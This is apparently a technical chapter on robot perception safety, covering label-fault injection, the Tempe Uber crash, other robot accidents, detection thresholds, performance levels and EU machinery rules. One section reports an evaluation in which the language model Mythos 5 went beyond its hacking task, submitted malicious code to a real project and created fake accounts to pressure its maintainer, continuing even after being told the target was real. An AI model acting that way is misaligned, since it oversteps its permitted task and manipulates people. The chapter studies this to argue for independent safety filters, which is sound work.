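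In a simulated warehouse, testers might first relabel a worker as a carton in the robot's estimate of its surroundings. A robot with the rule "stop if a person is within two metres" then hits the worker, but one with the rule "stop if anything is within two metres" still stops. If the testers next delete the worker from the estimate, both robots drive on, and the only protection left is something that doesn't use the estimate, such as a bumper that cuts the power on contact.

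The injected errors should resemble real ones. A detector that misses a kneeling worker in one camera frame will probably miss the same worker in the next, because the posture and the lighting haven't changed. If engineers inject misses into random single frames, the tracker will fill most of the gaps and the robot will look safer than it is. The pedestrian tracker that Taiwo and Ekechi tested can fill two missed detections in a row, so a useful test would inject three in a row. Other errors worth injecting are a label that keeps changing, a position that is 20 centimetres off, and an estimate that is half a second old.

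Another useful test is to make the robot suddenly detect a worker in front of it who isn't there, and check whether its emergency stop throws cartons at a real worker standing nearby.

Label-fault injection identifies which detector mistakes the rest of the robot cannot tolerate, but only among the mistakes that somebody thought to test. It does not measure how often the detector makes each mistake, so engineers have to measure that separately.

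### Broken parts and parts that work as designed

Car engineers make a related distinction. The ISO 26262 standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken sensor or a memory chip that corrupts a number. A newer standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Its term for the underlying problem is a *functional insufficiency*.

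If a MiR safety scanner misses a worker's foot because the foot is below its scanning plane, the scanner is not faulty. It would pass every inspection, and a new one of the same model would miss the foot too.

ISO 21448 recognises two kinds of insufficiency. The specification may be incomplete, as when nobody wrote down what a car should do about pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Or the specification may be fine and the performance inadequate, as when a detector is supposed to find pedestrians and misses some of them in the dark. The standard also asks engineers to look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose an insufficiency, such as low sun or a wet road. (Despite the similar name, these are not the trigger conditions of a safety rule.)

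The substitution test identifies whether recognition or the rule failed. Either can fail because it was broken, which is a fault, or while working as its designers intended, which is an insufficiency. For example, a cracked lens and a detector trained only on standing adults can both cause a recognition failure. A technician can fix the lens in an afternoon, but the detector needs new training data, and every other robot of the same model has the same problem.

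### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

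| Seconds before impact | How the system labelled the woman | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
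| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. It then withheld emergency braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

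The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor management of safety risks. The substitution test concerns only the driving system. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so everything that went wrong inside it was an insufficiency rather than a fault.

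The radar detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, but the system labelled her incorrectly and never as a pedestrian. This was clearly a failure of recognition, not detection.

The changing labels did more damage than any one of them would have alone. The system predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but each time the label changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. This was also a recognition failure, because it made the estimate of her movement wrong. Uber later fixed it by keeping an object's past positions when its label changes, which did not require a better detector.

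The treatment of "other" objects is a less obvious case. The system assigned them no goal and assumed they would stay where they were, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. No sensor had measured the woman as stationary; the designers had used an assumption to fill a gap in the evidence. The substitution test classifies this as a recognition failure, since her true speed and direction would have corrected it. But the underlying mistake was to treat an object whose motion was unknown as stationary, which a rule about evidence is meant to prevent.

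The system also gave no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, and according to the NTSB, its design made no allowance for jaywalking. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure a speed. Substituting the correct label for a moment would therefore probably not have saved her, but substituting it throughout might have. Substituting her actual path would have given the planner the information it needed. The failure was in recognition, specifically in prediction, but an incomplete specification caused it.

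The rule failures came in the last 1.2 seconds. By then the estimate correctly showed that something was in the car's path and a collision was imminent. The label was still wrong, but a correct one would have made no difference because the emergency procedure depended on how hard the car would have to brake.

Uber's system defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration changes). In an emergency it began *action suppression*, a one-second pause in which it checked the hazard and searched for another path while the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the pause, it braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed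 gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause to keep false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. That was a real concern, but the pause worked badly with the car's braking rule, which allowed hard braking only when it would prevent the collision completely. The one-second pause used up distance that could have made that possible. The car was following its rules, so this was not an enforcement failure.

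### How much each failure cost

Would it have been enough to brake for an object that the system could not identify? At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 243 feet, or 74 metres, from the point of collision and travelling at 44.8 mph, which is 20 metres per second. By then the label had already changed twice. The distance needed to stop from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $a$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29 \text{ metres}.$$

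This assumes full braking from the first instant. With the jerk limit, the system needed $7/5 = 1.4$ seconds to build up to full braking. In that time the car would have covered about 26 metres and slowed to about 15 metres per second. It would have needed another 16 metres to stop, for a total of about 42 metres, well short of 74. Even with a full second of action suppression first, it would have needed about 62 metres. A rule that required braking for any object in the roadway with an unsettled label would therefore have saved the woman's life without the system identifying her.

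The car still had some time to spare when the label finished switching between "vehicle" and "other". It was 2.7 seconds and about 50 metres from impact.

The rule would need careful wording, though. At 3.9 seconds the woman was not in the car's lane, and a car that brakes for everything in the next lane can't drive in a city. The rule would have to apply only to objects whose label or movement had not settled. How many needless stops that would cause is a separate question.

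The same arithmetic applies to the final emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and, judging from the logged speeds, had 21 or 22 metres left. Braking at a full 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 20. Removing action suppression alone, with the 5 m/s³ jerk limit still in place, would have reduced it only to somewhere between 31 and 36 mph.

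The car itself could brake much harder. The Tempe police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes need a moment to take effect, so a low-speed collision is a more realistic guess than a complete stop.

A simulation by Volvo supports this. The SUV came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in how the woman walked. It began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's system registered an emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave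 her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed the sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse.

Uber ran its own replay, feeding the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software, which had many changes. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact.

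This was not a proper substitution test, because Uber had changed recognition and the emergency rules together. Ideally, somebody would have run all four combinations of old and new. A rough calculation can fill in the two that are missing:

| | Old emergency rules | New emergency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old recognition | The actual crash, at 39 mph | A crash at about 25 mph |
| New recognition | The car stops in time | The car brakes more than 4 seconds before impact (Uber's replay) |

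In the top-right case, the new rules had no action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The 25 mph figure assumes the 7 m/s² limit stayed the same. In the bottom-left case, a car with 80 metres to stop needs to brake at only about 2.5 m/s², so the old system would not have registered an emergency and its bad emergency rules would not have applied.

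The crash as a whole was a recognition failure, because a correct estimate from the start would have prevented it under the old rules. From 1.2 seconds onwards, it was also a rule failure. Both findings led to useful repairs. An investigator who ran the test only from the beginning would have missed the problem with the emergency rules, which would have been just as dangerous the next time somebody stepped out from behind a parked van.

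Label-fault injection could have exposed much of this beforehand. If a simulated pedestrian's label had changed every few tenths of a second, the system would have kept discarding the pedestrian's tracking history, and the simulated car would have kept driving.

### The packing plant in South Korea

In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant in South Korea grabbed a man and crushed him against a conveyor belt, and he later died. News outlets around the world ran headlines saying the robot had mistaken him for a box. The Yonhap news agency reported that he worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run.

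One police officer, speaking to the Associated Press, rejected the idea that the robot had confused a person with a box. The officer said that its sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. Another officer described the robot as a simple machine that picked up boxes and put them on pallets, with no advanced AI.

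Nothing in these police statements suggests that the robot had any way to tell a man from a box, which it would need in order to mistake one for the other. If the man was holding a box, the sensor may well have detected it correctly. Investigators could then supply the true state, "a man is standing at the conveyor", and the robot's behaviour would not change, because its program had no way to use that information. That would make this a rule failure, since the robot had a rule about boxes but apparently none about people.

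If the sensor had reacted to the man's body when no box was in the right position, the substitution test would instead point to a recognition failure, because the correct estimate, "no box here", would have kept the arm still. Even then, a better box detector would be a poor fix, because the machine could still crush someone standing next to a real box.

These early reports don't establish whether the robot had a fence or a gate switch, whether somebody had bypassed it for the inspection, or why the arm had power while a person was within reach. If a working safeguard should have cut the power and didn't, this was an enforcement failure. Police were also considering a technical defect and human error.

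### The red light in Tallinn

On October 26, 2026, a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies drove onto a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, and collided with a city bus. The bus driver braked hard, and up to nine passengers fell and were hurt. The city's transport company said the robot had entered the crossing on a red light (ERR, *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*).

El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports Starship's explanation. It was dark, and a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights. From the robot's position, the pedestrian signal lined up with the vehicle signal, which made them harder to tell apart. The robot's light sensor had also not worked properly.

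The robot would presumably have waited if it had read the signal as red, so the first verdict is a recognition failure. The causes seem to be mixed. A defective light sensor would be a fault, while the billboard and the overlapping signals are triggering conditions that could confuse even a robot with no faults. Replacing the sensor might therefore not be enough to prevent another failure.

In Estonia, a delivery robot with a green light must also make sure that it is safe to cross, and give way, according to an official quoted in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. A robot that followed that rule and detected the bus should have stayed on the pavement, however it had classified the light. Starship said that the absence of vehicles approaching the robot may have contributed to its decision to cross, but a bus was close enough to hit it.

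The robot may have failed to detect the bus, which would be a second recognition failure. Or it may have checked for traffic too early, checked only in certain directions, or given the signal more weight than the traffic, which would be rule failures. Starship's accounts don't settle which happened, and its internal investigation was still under way when it gave them. Investigators could find out with a substitution test, correcting the robot's information about the signal in one replay and about the bus's position in another. If the robot still crosses when it has the right information about the bus and the wrong information about the light, its rule relies too heavily on the light.

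The same experiment would have made a good test before deployment, with a simulated bus approaching and a red signal that the robot reads as green.

Starship said that its robots had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026). This is some evidence that the robots usually read the signals there correctly. It would be better evidence if we knew how many crossings took place after dark, with the billboard lit and a bus coming. A robot with a bad rule about traffic could also cross safely thousands of times, because the rule matters only when the robot misreads the light and a vehicle is close.

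*Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026) reports that Starship changed its delivery route to avoid the junction while it investigated. This was a sensible first step because it works whether recognition or the rule failed, but it does nothing about other junctions with similar lights.

### When correct information does not change the action

So far, we have assumed that a robot with the right information and a good rule will behave well unless something like a wet floor gets in the way. An experiment on a software agent gives us a reason to doubt this for robots that run on language models.

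In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model went beyond its task and attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack the model referred to the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise.

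That sounds like a recognition failure. The model had apparently mistaken a real person for a simulated one, and the obvious repair would be to give it better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that repair in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using what was in effect a substitution test. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on in its long task, from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator producing the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the situation.

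The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, most of its answers described the attack as harmful and outside the scope of its task. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every observed run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The test implies that a lack of correct information does not explain the attacks. The model could state the relevant limit when asked, so this looks most like an enforcement failure. The 3 runs that went against an explicit instruction are hard to describe as anything else. The instruction reduced attacks far more than the facts did, but the researchers tested it only together with the 16 additions, so its effect alone is unknown.

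An important difference from the Tempe replay is that engineers can overwrite a conventional robot's state estimate, but can only give a language model text, which it may not treat as true. Mythos 5's answers to direct questions suggest that it could draw the right conclusion from the text, but not that it was relying on that conclusion during the task.

For a robot that runs on such a model, improving recognition alone may not be enough. A better camera, or a detector that adds "this is a person" to the model's input, will help if the model failed to recognise the person, but it will do little if the model recognises the person and continues anyway. That robot needs a separate safety filter that can block the movement regardless of the model's output. It also needs testing on what it does during a long and difficult task, because Mythos 5 would have answered correctly on a benchmark that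 only tests whether a model can tell that an action would be harmful.

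## How sure the robot must be, and how often it may be wrong

A separate safety filter needs a rule for when to block a dangerous movement, but a detector gives it only a confidence score, such as 0.02 for "person". The designers have to choose the score at which the robot stops, then work out how often a robot with that setting will still hit someone.

### When to treat an object as a person

Suppose the warehouse robot detects an object ahead that has probability $p$ of being a person. If the robot stops for what turns out to be a jacket, it wastes some time, with a penalty of $c_{stop}$. If it drives on and the object is a person, it hits them, with a penalty of $c_{hit}$. Stopping for a person and driving past a jacket are both correct and have no penalty.

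On average, driving on costs $p \times c_{hit}$ and stopping costs $(1-p) \times c_{stop}$. The robot should stop when driving on would cost more, and rearranging that condition gives

$$p > \frac{c_{stop}}{c_{stop} + c_{hit}}.$$

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability that an object is a person exceeds a threshold of 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. So it should stop even for an object with a 0.02% chance of being a person.

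Every threshold implies a judgement about how much worse an injury is than an unnecessary stop, even though many people dislike making that comparison. A robot that ignores all objects with a probability below 0.5 of being a person behaves as if hitting a worker were no worse than stopping for a jacket.

The formula assumes that driving towards a person always ends in a collision. If workers step out of the way nine times in ten, the expected harm from driving on falls to a tenth and the threshold rises to about 0.001. The formula also considers only two options, driving on and stopping. Slowing down is usually less disruptive than stopping, so it can make sense at even lower probabilities, as long as it leaves the robot time to take a better look.

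### Scores are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the detector is right. For example, about 30% of the objects with a calibrated score of 0.3 are people. Designers can check this by collecting a few hundred objects with scores near 0.3 and counting the people among them.

The same check is hardly practical at a score of 0.0001. Ten thousand objects with that score should include one person, so the designers would need about a million objects to find 100 people and estimate the rate to within 20% or so. Somebody would also have to label them all correctly. If the labellers mistake one harmless object in a thousand for a person, they will wrongly label about 1,000 objects as people, in a set that contains only about 100 real people.

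Calibration also depends on the conditions in which the designers collected their data. A score that corresponds to a probability of 0.01 on a busy day shift will correspond to a much lower probability at night, when the aisles are nearly empty. The more dangerous error is a score that is too low for a particular group. If the training images contained almost nobody kneeling, the detector may give kneeling workers tiny scores even though its scores are well calibrated on average. Lowering the threshold does not help a worker whom the detector never proposed as a candidate, because that worker has no score.

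Conformal prediction gives a set of guesses instead of a single guess. It does not need calibrated scores, but it would still need about 10,000 examples for an error rate of 0.0001.

Designers can at least count the needless stops that a low threshold causes. Suppose the robot passes 20,000 harmless objects a day and 0.5% of them score above the threshold. It will make 100 needless stops a day, or about one every ten minutes over 16 hours. At the costs given above, those stops are worthwhile only if they prevent at least one collision every 100 days. Few warehouses would use a robot that would collide that often without them, so this many stops probably means that the low scores overstate the chance that an object is a person.

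### Why false alarms are dangerous

Needless stops can also give people a reason to bypass a safeguard or switch it off. Brandt (2023), in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, an article for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, imagines two robots that differ only in the force that makes them stop. One stops at 1 newton and the other at 50, and on a simplified reading of the guidelines both are sensitive enough to prevent injury. But the first also stops for a loose cable or an accidental touch, which slows production.

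Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000, but a frustrated supervisor switches it off for 1% of the time, or about five minutes in an eight-hour shift. The robot will now fail to stop for about one person in 100, which is a hundred times as often, and even a perfect detector would not reduce that rate much. Designers can weaken a safeguard in the same way, as Uber did with its one-second pause before emergency braking.

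A robot that detects danger everywhere may be unable to move. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, named this the *freezing robot problem*. A typical planner predicts where each pedestrian might be over the next few seconds and avoids all those places. In a dense crowd, these areas cover every route, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours, even though people are walking through the same crowd without difficulty.

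Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions are not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk, there might be no gap wide enough. People get through because others make room for them. The two researchers therefore built a model that predicts the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together, including how each makes way for the others. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, its routes were about as good as those of the real pedestrians, or better.

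This makes the robot also depend on recognising whether the people around it will make room. A worker wearing headphones and facing a shelf won't. A threshold of 0.0001 can also make the robot freeze when there is no crowd, because it has to keep clear of every jacket and stack of boxes that might conceivably be a person.

### From errors per image to errors per hour

Designers who can't lower the threshold any further need to know how many people the robot will still miss. Detector tests usually report misses per image, which makes it hard to estimate how many injuries will result.

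Suppose a detector misses 1% of the people in single frames, and the robot has ten frames in which to detect a worker. If the misses were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance of missing the worker in all ten would be

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20},$$

which is effectively never. But now suppose that 9 workers in every 1,000 are in a posture that the detector never recognises, and that it misses the other 991 in only 0.1% of frames. The average is still about 1%:

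$$0.009 \times 1 + 0.991 \times 0.001 \approx 0.01.$$

The chance of missing a worker in all ten frames is now 0.009. Adding ninety more frames would hardly lower it, because the same posture causes the miss in every frame.

Counting misses per *encounter* is more useful. An encounter is one occasion on which the robot will hit a person unless it detects them. It lasts from the first moment the robot could detect the person to the last moment it could still stop. Ten misses of the same worker in one encounter then count as one, so shared causes no longer distort the result.

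Take a robot that has two encounters an hour and misses one person in 10,000. The rate of dangerous events is

$$2 \times 0.0001 = 0.0002 \text{ per hour},$$

or one every 5,000 hours. That is about once a year for a robot that works 14 hours a day. A warehouse with 50 such robots could expect one a week.

### Performance levels

The machinery safety standard ISO 13849-1 defines five *performance levels*, from a to e, by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. According to *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Keyence, level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours ($10^{-6}$ per hour). Brandt writes that most industrial robot applications need level d, and that the limit applies to the whole safety function, including any external sensors.

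At 0.0002 events an hour, the warehouse robot exceeds that limit by a factor of 200. To meet it, the detector would have to miss no more than one person in two million. Alternatively, the warehouse could separate people and robots so that they meet once every 100 hours instead of twice an hour.

The comparison is informal, however. The switch manufacturer IDEC quotes a definition in which a performance level describes the ability of the "safety-related parts of control systems" to perform a safety function. This covers failures such as a sticking relay or a circuit that stops responding, but not functional insufficiencies such as a detector's tendency to miss kneeling workers.

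A camera system could therefore have electronics that meet level d and still miss one worker in a hundred. A customer who reads "PL d" on a data sheet should find out whether the rating covers missed detections. If it doesn't, the manufacturer needs a separate argument about perception, with evidence of how often the detector misses people in the conditions where the robot will work.

Still, $10^{-6}$ is a sensible yardstick for that argument. A crushed leg is just as serious when the electronics were working, and it would be strange to allow the relay only one dangerous failure in a million hours but allow the camera one in 5,000.

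### Adding a second detector

Adding a second detector can reduce misses if the robot stops whenever either one detects a person. If the second detector also misses one person in 10,000 and its misses are independent of the first one's, both will miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. With two encounters an hour, the rate is $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, one-fiftieth of the limit for level d.

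But two detectors often fail for the same reason. Let $n$ be the number of encounters per hour, $q$ the chance that one detector misses a person, and $\beta$ the share of its misses that have a cause which also defeats the other. The rate at which both miss is

$$n\,q\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,q].$$

With $n = 2$, $q = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this comes to about $10^{-5}$ per hour, still ten times the limit. Because one miss in twenty has a shared cause, the second detector reduces the rate only 20-fold instead of 10,000-fold. To meet level d, the shared fraction would have to be below about 0.5%.

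Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. ISO 13849-1 awards points for measures against them and requires at least 65, according to Keyence's *PL Parameters*. Points for separating the wiring, for example, are good evidence that a power surge won't destroy both channels, but not that two detectors trained on the same photographs will fail on different people.

Designers have to consider what makes a detector miss somebody and choose a second one that does not have the same weakness. Three causes account for many of the hard cases:

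| Why the first camera misses a worker | A second detector likely to miss too | A better choice |
|---|---|---|
| A pallet or box hides the worker | Any camera or scanner with the same view | A camera on the ceiling or across the aisle |
| The worker is kneeling or lying down | Another model trained mostly on standing people | Motion detection, or a laser scanner at the right height |
| A protective suit hides the worker's shape | Another model trained on ordinary clothes | Motion detection, or any sensor that stops for all objects |

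Every choice in the last column has weaknesses of its own. Motion detection, for instance, may miss someone who is holding still.

The value of $\beta$ is also hard to measure. Designers can run both detectors on the same encounters and count what fraction of the first detector's misses the second also misses. To be 95% confident that this fraction is below 0.5%, they would need about 600 misses by the first detector, with the second catching all of them. If the first detector misses once in 10,000 encounters and there are two encounters an hour, collecting 600 misses would take three million hours.

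### How long a test would have to run

Testing the complete robot takes just as long. If dangerous events happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $\lambda$, the testers need a run so long that a robot at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it without an event:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

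| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Test hours needed with no event |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 |
| b | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| c | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 million |
| d | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| e | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |

Three million hours is about 340 years for one robot running day and night, or three and a half years for a hundred of them. If one dangerous event happens during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. The result would apply only to the tested software version, in buildings like those used for the test, so a company that retrains its detector every few months would never finish.

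Staged tests are quicker because they leave out the hours when nobody is near the robot. To show that a detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000, testers need 30,000 encounters without a miss. With dummies or simulated workers at one encounter a minute, that takes 500 hours. But the testers have to decide how many of the figures should be kneeling. If they all stand upright, the detector will do very well, but the result will be a poor guide to how it performs around real workers.

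Deliberately difficult scenes also make it practical to study shared misses, because a detector might produce 600 misses in an afternoon. Those misses need to come from many different scenes, since 600 consecutive frames of one crouching worker amount to a single observation.

### What current detectors achieve

Published figures for AI person detection around industrial machines are scarce. The most detailed come from Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. Their system has to stop a fixed robot arm when a person comes near but let it keep working when an automated vehicle does. They set up the arm in a laboratory modelled on a production hall, with three cameras on the ceiling.

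The team looked for scenes that are difficult for typical detectors, including workers partly hidden behind objects and workers covered from head to foot. They labelled people 7,532 times across 2,520 test frames, and the detector missed 1,897 of these, or 25.2%. It would presumably do much better on an ordinary shift, because most workers are standing in plain view most of the time, so the figure is more useful as a warning about its performance when they aren't.

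The team aimed for performance level b, which allows fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that combining nine consecutive frames would be enough, because

$$0.2518^9 \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

This compares a rate per group of nine frames with a limit per hour. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 12,000 such groups. If somebody were in view the whole time, the system would miss them for nine frames in a row about once every 20 hours, which is thousands of times over the limit. Correcting the units raises the number of frames needed from nine to fifteen, which is still only half a second.

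The bigger problem is independence, which Kurzidem and colleagues say their calculation depends on. Their detector missed, among others, a worker bending down to tie a shoe and a worker carrying a box that hid most of the body from the camera. Tying a shoe takes several seconds, or well over a hundred frames, and the detector may miss the worker in all of them.

They use the three camera angles to detect people hidden from one side, and a conventional motion detector for people in unusual postures. *PROTECT*, a Fraunhofer IKS page about the same project, describes motion detection as an extra layer for people who are concealed or look unfamiliar, such as those in protective gear. These choices match the analysis of shared causes well. The 25.2% is for the learned detector without the motion detector, so it does not show how much the combination helps.

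Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif also used redundancy, with several methods for finding people and their joint positions. They report that in a real-world test their system reliably detected people and stopped robots before a collision, and conclude that AI-based detection in safety functions is "not impossible". That is a fair conclusion from a successful demonstration, but showing that such a system meets level d would take far more evidence.

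None of these results comes close to supporting a miss rate as low as one in 10,000 encounters, and even that rate is 200 times too high. For now, a learned detector is easier to justify as an addition to some other protection than as a worker's only protection from a robot arm.

### What certifiers and the law require

Certifiers have few detailed rules for learned detectors. According to Kurzidem and colleagues, existing machinery standards mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software, with little guidance on how to show that AI meets them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report on methods and risk factors. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still partly at the committee-draft stage in April 2026.

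The Fraunhofer team therefore borrowed a procedure from the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800. Developers define safety requirements, specify and collect data, choose a model, measure its performance and deal with the weaknesses they find, repeating these steps until they have enough evidence. The procedure relies heavily on the *operational design domain*, a written description of the conditions in which the system must work. In its description, the team assumes that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. A certifier can compare such a description with the test data and notice, for example, that it allows workers to kneel but the test set contains nobody kneeling.

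In the European Union, such detectors will come under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The text consolidated in May (European Union, 2026) is stricter for learned safety components than for conventional ones. Manufacturers can declare that an ordinary device for detecting people, such as a light curtain, complies if they have fully applied suitable EU-recognised standards. For a safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", they must involve an independent testing organisation called a *notified body*. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that this requirement has no exceptions.

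If the learned component is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that component, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026). Somebody still has to check that the robot can stop in the time remaining after detection.

The term "self-evolving" may not cover a detector whose parameters never change after it leaves the factory. Intertek (2025) argues that it generally does, because a trained model can respond to patterns it has not met before, but Intertek sells certification services and so benefits from a broad reading. The Commission's guide was unfinished in April 2026 and will not be binding. A manufacturer would be unwise to assume that the term excludes such a detector, since discovering late that it needs a notified body could delay a product for months.

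The Regulation sets no maximum rate of missed detections. It requires manufacturers to establish the limits of each safety function as part of their risk assessment. It also forbids the machine to change its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, where this could cause danger. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year in case the authorities ask for it. After an accident, these records could help investigators reconstruct the robot's estimate of the situation, though not the situation itself.

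In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements would apply directly. It requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are machinery standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. In principle, manufacturers will no longer need two separate assessments, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains.

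Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery without binding AI-specific duties for two years. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, and whose driver has no record showing why. Most of this gap would exist even if machinery had stayed in the group, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for the remaining products by a year, also to 2 August 2028. Machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements.

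### Deliberate deception

All the rates so far describe accidents. Someone who wants to deceive a detector will look for inputs on which it fails, and the chance of a miss on those may be close to 1, however low the detector's average miss rate is. A second detector may not help much, because an attacker can look for inputs that deceive both. Three million hours without an incident in a warehouse provide no evidence about this risk, which depends on whether anyone wants to deceive the robot and has the opportunity.

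The Machinery Regulation separately requires control systems, where the circumstances and risks call for it, to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to danger. European standards bodies are preparing a standard for this, EN 50742, but it concerns protection against corruption, so it may offer little help when a scene misleads a camera without altering any software. Manufacturers and others asked to delay the Regulation's cyber-safety provisions, including this requirement, but in April the European Commission did not expect to grant the delay.

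## Protecting people without having to identify them

A person disguised as a stack of boxes could fool a person detector, but not a gate switch, which cuts the robot's power whenever the gate opens. Engineers have protected people this way for as long as there have been industrial robots, using triggers so simple that misidentifying a person cannot defeat them. These triggers still rest on assumptions, and they require more floor space and slower operation.

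### Fences, light curtains and scanners

A gate switch of this kind, called an *interlock*, senses only whether the gate is closed. Its designers assume that a closed gate means nobody is inside. That assumption fails if a technician walks in and a colleague closes the gate and restarts the robot. The restart button therefore belongs outside the fence, where the whole area is visible. An interlock also gives no protection if somebody tapes down the switch.

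A *light curtain* is a row of parallel light beams between two posts, and the robot stops when anything interrupts a beam. The curtain has to stand far enough from the robot that it can stop before a person who crosses the beams reaches it. Someone who steps all the way through and stands on the far side no longer interrupts any beam. Many plants also switch the curtain off briefly to let pallets through, and a person can walk in beside one.

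A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, usually in one horizontal plane, and the robot stops if any reading falls inside a protective zone. This protects people only if they cross the plane and reflect enough light. Besides the feet that MiR's scanners miss, a scanner near the floor misses an arm reaching out from a shelf above its plane.
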